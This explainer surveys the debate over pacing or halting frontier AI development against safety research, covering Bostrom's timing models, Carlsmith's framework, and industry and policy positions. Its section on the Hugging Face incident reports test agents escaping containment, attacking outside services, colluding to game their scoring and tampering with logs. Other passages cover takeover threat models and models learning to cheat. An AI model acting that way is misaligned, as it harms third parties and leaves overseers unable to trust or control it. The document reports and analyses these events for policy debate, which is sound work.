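# Balancing AI safety research against pressure for capability progress

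## What is being balanced, and who argues for which balance

A company that develops artificial intelligence has limited computing power, skilled staff, money and time. It divides these between capability research, meant to make AI systems do more or perform better, and safety research, meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. That harm may come from people misusing a system or from the system's own behaviour. Governments face a related choice when they fund research, and a harder one when they decide what to demand of companies. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

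### How companies make a frontier model

Work on a frontier model starts with pre-training. The company runs a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers step by step so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Most of the model's basic abilities come from this stage, which is the longest and most expensive, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

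In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software. A person, another model or a program that checks the answer scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers use the same procedure to teach a model to solve harder problems and to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

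Once deployed, a model works for customers or inside the company, often with tools such as a web browser and the ability to run code. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Meanwhile, the company has usually started building a successor, and the current model may be helping. Recursive self-improvement is this loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round.

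Safety and capability work compete for resources at each of these stages. Chips running an experiment on how models cheat their graders cannot train the next model at the same time. The two also compete for people, since an engineer who can run a large training job is useful to both. UA.News reported that in autumn 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Calendar time is the least flexible of the shared resources. During three weeks of testing before a release, customers do not have the product and a rival may overtake it.

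A developer's safety share is the part of its compute, staff or budget that goes to safety research. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost to a safety measure. For example, a filter that checks every answer uses chips and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Spillover is capability gained as a side effect of safety research, or the reverse. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make it safer and certainly makes it easier to sell, so much research is hard to classify as only safety or only capability work.

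### What safety researchers are trying to achieve

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a misaligned assistant asked to tidy an overfull inbox might delete everything instead of archiving the old newsletters, because an empty inbox satisfies the words of the request.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people see what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. For example, a shop may let an AI system answer complaints but have a clerk approve every refund above £50. The shop then has almost no oversight of smaller refunds, which matters if the system issues thousands of them.

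Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. For example, a tenant whose spam filter keeps discarding the landlord's emails can see only that they are missing. A researcher who traces the filter's computation might find that it reacts to the word "deposit", and could then predict which other emails it will discard.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. The model's chain of thought is like a pupil's written working in a mathematics test. A teacher who reads the working can often tell whether the pupil understood the problem or copied the answer, which is hard to tell from the answer alone. But a pupil can copy an answer and invent the working afterwards, and a model can likewise write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

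### Influencing the order in which technologies arrive

The idea that safety work should run ahead of capability work comes from an argument about technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), started from the premise that probably nobody can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because many states act on their own, surveillance has limits, and a complete ban is very hard to achieve. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity.

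He argued that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He called the resulting policy differential technological development. It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear ahead of biological weapons. A development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a trusted country gets it first. For frontier models, the policy applies to lines of research within a single technology, so tools for inspecting a model should exist before the model does.

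Bostrom's original argument fits AI less neatly than its popularity might suggest. He limited his pessimism about bans to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Joe Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI needs large quantities of specialised chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone who wants to restrain it some leverage. He adds that improvements in algorithms are much harder to police than chips. Bostrom also listed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology. People who agree that the order in which technologies arrive matters can still disagree about where powerful AI belongs in that order.

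### Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, breaks the problem into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back capability development when safety requires it.

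In an earlier essay, Carlsmith uses a simplified model to show how safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint fit together. Each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has developed or deployed so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could develop or deploy safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its safety range. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition through a dark cave, where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The slime represents loss of control over AI. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime has melted.

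In an invented example, a developer's capability frontier is at 60 on an arbitrary scale and the edge of its safety range is at 70. If capability grows by 5 points a month and the safety range by 3, the margin of 10 shrinks by 2 a month and disappears after five months. The developer could prevent this by raising safety progress to 5 points a month, cutting capability growth to 3, or moving people from capability work to safety work until both grow by 4. If the estimate of the safety range is uncertain by 4 points either way, the true edge may be at 66. The margin would then last three months, and a developer that trusted its central estimate would spend the next two months outside the range without knowing it.

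"Balance" covers both more safety work and slower capability work, and the margin a careful developer needs depends on the quality of measurement. Carlsmith grants that the model leaves out a great deal. Real capability has many dimensions, and safety comes in degrees. There are also several developers, each with its own capability frontier and safety range, so one developer's caution does not guarantee another's. He notes that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might set no limit on the safety range. Much of the disagreement over balance is about where that limit lies.

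### From the pause letter to pacing

Restraining AI capabilities became a public issue with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, lists 31,810 signatures. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or for the withdrawal of systems already on the market.

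No leading company announced such a pause. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be risky. They thought it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described 2023 and 2024 as a peak of worry in which some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, and wrote that a backlash was bound to follow.

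In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies raised the subject again. In June Amodei asked for mandatory government testing of AI models for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the plan. On 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, though he noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow development voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’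 With Pace of AI* (2026).

Later that month, Amodei (2026) gave the idea its current name in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because of the speed of recursive self-improvement since about the summer and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He still thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to doing human psychology on bacteria. His proposals included embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic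 World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and said they wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Each such step is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability beyond which a developer must show stronger safeguards before continuing. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him. Both men had signed the 2023 statement about the difficulty of stopping. They have not strictly reversed it, since a limit that rises with confidence in safety is less than a stop, but their emphasis has changed considerably.

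The agreement among a few chief executives does not extend to the whole field. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Cheng (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Judging by the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, the Chinese response was to call pacing a "Cold War tactic".

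### Three positions

Some people want companies to build more capable systems as quickly as they can, treating safety as part of ordinary engineering and facing few new rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out a view like this in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and entrepreneur, is a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that advocates rapid development.

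Others want capability to keep advancing, but no faster than safety work can follow. Amodei and Altman have both taken this position since September 2026, and Pachocki's call for caution also fits it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In its undated statement *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI asks for restraint only with the most capable AI, and favours spreading AI of roughly present-day ability everywhere, with minimal additional regulation for most developers.

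A third group wants to stop frontier development worldwide. Its best-known organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leading figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Andrea Miotti and his co-authors argue for a global halt in *A Narrow Path*. The halt need not be permanent. Carlsmith describes the institute's strategy as a global pause, followed by the enhancement of human intelligence, after which the enhanced people would work on the alignment problem. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for much less, a halt of at least six months on development above a fixed level of capability. A signature on that letter is weak evidence of someone's current position. Musk, for example, signed it and announced his own AI company that July.

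## Deciding whether human control and understanding should come first

People who want to pace frontier development and people who want to stop it agree that a developer should be able to understand and correct its present models before it builds much stronger ones. Most of their opponents also value control, but think it will improve through ordinary engineering or that waiting for it would do more harm than good.

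### Loss of control may be permanent

One argument for caution is that losing control of powerful AI may be permanent, whereas a society that waits too long to build it can still do so later. This holds only if powerful AI could escape human control, people could not undo the loss, and waiting makes the loss less likely. If developers learn nothing while they wait, the delay postpones the risk without reducing it.

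In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are most concerned about irreversible harm. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt. They think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, wars or new biological weapons caused by AI, but not a system able to disempower it permanently. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, which Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

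Carlsmith writes that if someone admits that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, but still rejects restraint, their plan for those scenarios is to die. He concludes that people should at least build the ability to slow AI development, in case the evidence becomes more worrying.

The main objection is that delay also does permanent harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which he thinks superintelligence could prevent. Someone who dies during the delay cannot benefit later. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering a dangerous operation for severe heart disease that will otherwise be fatal. Amodei wants to slow down but also takes this objection seriously, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

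His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

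The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people already have, the same formula would give a limit of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The result also concerns only average life expectancy, and a gamble can raise the average even if most people would refuse it.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work lowers the risk over time. In an invented example that uses his life expectancies, launching now carries a 20% risk, and a year of safety work would reduce it to 15%. Launching now gives an average of 0.80 × 1,400, or 1,120 years of life. About 2.5% of people would die during a year's wait, so waiting gives roughly 0.975 × 0.85 × 1,400 plus the year itself, or 1,161 years, which is better. Once another year would reduce the risk only from 5% to 4%, launching is better, because it gives 1,330 years and waiting gives about 1,311.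 In most of his scenarios, the best delay is a few years at most. He recommends launching at once if the risk is low, and never launching if the risk is extreme and safety work achieves almost nothing.

These calculations count only people alive now. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors, including the perspective of someone who wants above all to avoid existential risk. His 2003 work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still classed *Optimal Timing* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

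In 2024 the economist Charles Jones studied a related choice, which Bostrom summarises as a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of income improves life as much as the one before, people might accept a 1% yearly risk, which adds up to about 33% over 40 years, in exchange for decades of fast growth. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, all future doublings together are worth only twice the first, and few people would risk their lives for them. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because they would then be risking their lives for the chance to live longer.

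Neither model supports haste in all cases. In the invented example, a year of safety work reduced risk by five percentage points, and waiting was then the better choice under Bostrom's own method. So the dispute depends largely on how much a year of safety work can reduce risk, and also on how well people carry out the delay. Carlsmith lists several ways restraint can backfire. It may concentrate power, let authoritarian states get ahead, provoke a political backlash, or create an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that reaches an unprepared society all at once.

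### AI that helps build AI may outrun the people studying it

Amodei's first reason for pacing was the speed of recursive self-improvement. His worry holds only if AI does a growing share of AI research, this makes research faster, and people's understanding of the models doesn't keep up.

Good evidence suggests that AI is doing more of the work of AI development. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Logan Kilpatrick of Google, which had not announced a slowdown, said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If coding took a third of a researcher's time, instant coding would raise output by half at most, because choosing questions, waiting for experiments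 and judging results would take as long as before.

An optimist can reply that AI will also speed up safety research, and that if safety and capability work both become ten times faster, the gap between them need not grow. Carlsmith agrees that automated safety research is very important, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but he adds that AI systems would also need time to do this work. Capability improvements are also easier to check. People can see that a program runs faster or that a problem has been solved, but an apparent improvement in alignment may not be real, especially if a misaligned model produced it. In November 2026, Amodei similarly warned against relying too heavily on safety research by systems that may not be trustworthy, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

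This difference is a reason for concern even if self-improvement is gradual. No one can tell from it when progress will become too fast to follow, and forecasts of that moment rest on much weaker evidence than reports of what AI does inside companies today.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. Some of them escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this in late July and later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

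Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, which has the same title, describes about 1,200 agents that ran in separate environments but communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents found a way to cheat on their test within hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

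Amodei worries about this degree of misalignment in more capable AI. He thinks that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training models on human judgements, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He said the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

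A sceptic can describe the same events as a security failure. OpenAI gave agents a hacking test in a container that leaked, and they cheated to get a better score. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei himself says. The obvious remedy would be a better container. Incidents at other companies partly support this reading. MeriTalk reported, for example, that a mistake in the test set-up had given a Meta model the internet access it used to hack another company.

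Researchers told Axios, however, that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Containing the agents also does not remove their tendency to cheat, which would persist in any job where they are scored. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

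The incident is strong evidence that large groups of agents can pursue a score in ways their developer did not want, and can try to hide it. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of AI takeover, since nobody has found that these agents sought power for its own sake. The investigators, three people working for six days on the premises of the company under investigation, could not settle every question about the agents' motives.

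### Whether extra time would be useful

Amodei saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, but he thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time. Present models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. Amodei calls the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI development with fewer mistakes, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models for longer.

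His argument that real models make safety research productive also seems to give a reason to build the next model quickly, since it will be a better object of study than this one. Bostrom applies this reasoning to AGI, meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. After it arrives, he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a return to the earlier rate. For many settings of his model, the best plan is therefore to move quickly to AGI and pause briefly before full deployment. For some settings, the best plan includes speeding up AGI development.

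But a pause before deployment protects people only from dangers that begin with deployment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Bostrom's plan also asks companies to stop when they have the most to gain by continuing, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Christiano instead thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later.

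Nobody knows how much researchers can still learn from present models. A year spent studying them is valuable if the methods developed also work on much stronger successors, but researchers could spend that year on the wrong problems if the dangerous behaviours appear only in stronger models.

### OpenAI's argument that alignment is not enough

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them (reported in Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). A year later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

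In this argument, what an AI system pursues is separate from people's ability to check and change what it does. For example, an honest nephew might invest his elderly uncle's savings exactly as the uncle would wish. But if the uncle can no longer follow the bank statements, he cannot spot a mistake or tell whether his nephew is honest.

One can object that OpenAI's case is impossible by definition. A perfectly aligned system would explain itself, accept correction and stop when asked, so a system that people could not control would not be perfectly aligned. People also already depend safely on things they do not understand, as most airline passengers do with jet engines.

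The passengers can rely on engineers and inspectors who understand the engine, but a system far beyond everyone's understanding would have no such inspectors. Even if the system obeyed every order, it could still decide most outcomes, because people would be choosing among options it had prepared. Nobody could confirm that it was perfectly aligned, so OpenAI's argument is more convincing about systems that people only believe to be aligned. In 2025, Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, found it odd that some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems but not to escape their controls, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*.

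A limit "relative to people" also assumes that AI and human abilities can be compared on a common scale. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any human without threatening human control, while a system only slightly better than people at persuasion might threaten it. Measuring the relevant abilities is a separate problem, and OpenAI concedes that any standard will need some judgement.

### Whether people should ever hand decisions to AI

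On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei thought humans would and should hand over authority to AI safely rather than fight to keep it. Axios relied on unnamed sources, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, rejected transferring control of society to AI, and earlier that month Altman had called for preserving human authority.

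Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to attribute this view to him. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have long promised faster and better decisions. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports his argument that even if the promise were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for it. He also distinguished doing tasks from governing, saying that an AI system might drive a car, design a drug or write a whole program while political decisions stayed with democratic institutions. CIOL reported that he accused rivals of talking about human agency while selling similar automation.

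The public record favours Amodei's account of his own views. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked for contrary evidence, and the closest he found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation. But what a chief executive wants may matter less than what happens as AI does more of the work. Suppose a city council asks an AI system for a budget, receives 4,000 pages and has a week to vote. The councillors still have legal power over the budget, but they can hardly exercise it.

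Mowshowitz calls plans to let AI systems take charge "handoverism". He thinks every plan for building superintelligence either leads to such a handover, is unstable or ends in something worse, and the only good alternative he knows of is not to build it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees. He would use monitoring and the help of aligned AI systems to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world, but he too thinks the present path does not lead to that outcome. Earlier, in June 2026, OpenAI described automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and left "deciding what is worth doing" to people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

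If AI systems remain unreliable, nearly everyone has a reason to keep humans in charge of decisions. But Amodei's argument from autocracy would apply even to an AI system that governed better than people do. Someone who cares only about good results could accept all his facts and still prefer to let such a system govern.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject many of the assumptions behind these arguments. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories. They argue that a new ability has little effect until companies build products around it and people and institutions adapt. They also distinguish capability from power, since a very capable system can do little unless people connect it to bank accounts, machines or networks. In their view, people can keep control by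 familiar means such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. On this view, human control is important but needs no special priority over capability, because both develop together over many years.

*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, held a similar view of the pace of progress in October 2025. He saw gradual improvement and a competitive market where others had predicted catastrophe. Albergotti noted that models that contributed to scientific discoveries still failed at simple tasks, and so would need human supervision.

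Other critics, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, doubt that present methods can lead to superintelligence. The news site Lebanon24 listed him among experts who do not believe current architectures can become extremely powerful, and mentioned companies that replaced staff with AI and then hired people again when it failed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that such models reason unreliably. But he also signed the 2023 pause letter, so critics can have doubts about superintelligence and still support regulation.

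Slow adoption is a good argument against predictions that AI will transform the whole economy within a year or two. It is a much weaker argument against recursive self-improvement, because a company that uses its model for its own research does not have to wait for customers or regulators to adapt. Sceptics about the methods must also account for the results of 2026, including a claimed solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto took that result as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic would be hard to catch. The result makes a confident prediction that progress will soon stall harder to defend, though it does not prove that progress will continue to superintelligence.

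The sceptics have a better case about the numbers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events from which to calculate the risk. But the lack of a measurement doesn't mean the risk is small.

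### Whether caution protects the leading companies

Some opponents think the safety argument serves the companies that make it. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that suit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar charge against Amodei's November 2026 essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules aimed at companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would oversee the officials with the power to switch AI off. Alberto reported that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described pacing as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

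The economic worry that safety rules burden small companies more than large ones is reasonable. If a rule costs every developer £10 million a year, a company with £10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a newcomer with £20 million pays half. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but a newcomer that wants to build frontier models would still face the full cost.

Anthropic's critics disagree, however, about what its scheme is. Le Pogam fears rules that are too demanding for small companies, while Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praises Amodei's essay but complains that the company lobbies for too little regulation. According to Common Dreams (2026), Bullock said the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would override some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He fears rules too weak to constrain a large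 company.

Both give good reasons to judge a proposal by its text and the company's lobbying rather than by an essay. Neither is evidence about whether models act against instructions. Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger, but a warning can be correct even if it is insincere.

### The criticism that balance is too little

Other critics accept most of the case for control but think pacing falls far short of what it requires. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, because he does not expect researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two. He would pause AI research and development as soon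 as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

His group also modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. Its median estimate is that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the waiting period would not be enough if safety needs years. Amodei would have to reply that a much shorter delay is enough if it is used well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

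Two other researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, think that approving models one by one could make matters worse. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies could keep taking the same risks with official approval.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave his lectures in a personal capacity. He guesses that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%. He expects policy to lower that chance, but still considers the risk exceptionally high, including some risk within six to 12 months. This is partly because models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating in training, and he thinks none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

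Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that violated it would face forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, which was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

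The definition of superintelligence may cause trouble because, in the sponsors' summary, it includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This is a much lower bar than AI far beyond human ability, and a court might decide that some existing models meet it. A permanent ban also fits poorly with the argument from irreversibility, which treats delay as tolerable because people can still have the benefits later. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing a temporary halt, though it could last for decades. They admit that even this would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

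### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is over factual questions, such as whether people could recover from a loss of control, how much automated research speeds up progress, and how much risk a year of safety work removes. An agent that resisted shutdown outside a test would be evidence against the "normal technology" view, and alignment methods that kept working through several generations of stronger models would weaken the case for a halt. Whether a rule favours large companies is also a factual question, which regulators could study by looking at who pays for it.

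How much to care about future generations is a question of value, and so is whether self-government is worth keeping when a machine would govern better. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on both facts and values, so Scher and colleagues could agree with Bostrom that the risk is 10% and still reject a launch that would be the better choice under his simplest model.

People can disagree about timing even when they share every factual belief. Suppose five years of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. A person with a life expectancy of five years has about a 37% chance of surviving the wait, if the yearly risk of death stays constant, so waiting would cut their chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to about 35%. For someone with a life expectancy of 60 years, waiting would raise that chance from 80% to about 87%. Someone who cares mainly about whether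 humanity survives would compare 80% with 95% and might want to wait much longer than five years.

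## Counting what goes to safety now and deciding how much should

A developer that wants to give safety more resources first has to know how much it gives now. The amount depends on what it counts as safety work and whether it measures staff, computing power or money. The published figures come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most describe a single week, team or announcement.

### How definitions change the share

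Suppose a company employs 1,000 technical staff. Forty work on alignment and interpretability. Another 60 build safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block questions about making nerve agents, and 100 work on security, which means stopping thieves from copying a model and AI agents from leaving their test environment. The company could honestly report that 4% of its technical staff work on safety if it counts only alignment and interpretability, 10% if it adds misuse, or 20% if it adds security as well.

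Which number matters depends on the danger a person fears most. For someone worried mainly that a model will pursue goals nobody gave it, the relevant figure is the 4%, and perhaps part of the security work, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face first had to escape their test environment. Someone more worried about AI-assisted terrorism would start with the misuse safeguards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines safety research much more broadly. It includes research on society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, such as faster repair of vulnerable software and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Much of this work happens outside AI companies, so a company's safety share excludes it however the company counts.

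The share also depends on which total is used. If the same company has another 1,000 people in sales, law and administration, and counts all 2,000 in the total, its three possible shares fall to 2%, 5% and 10%.

### Staff

Anthropic's transfers in autumn 2026 are the largest recent staffing change that a developer has announced with figures. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first few dozen people came mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models for users). More than 100 others followed, including some of the company's senior technical leaders. They are moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so a narrow definition of safety would exclude some of them. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which is useful work but not alignment research.

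These numbers show how much the safety share changes, not how large it is. A hundred people are 5% of a technical staff of 2,000 but 2% of a staff of 5,000. But a headcount understates the effect of moving a senior engineer who would be hard for a capability team to replace.

Counting by team has its own problems. Fortune (2024) reported in August that about 30 OpenAI employees had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. The figures came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher and critic who had belonged to the group and left in April. They show how quickly one group shrank, but are little help in estimating safety work elsewhere in the company.

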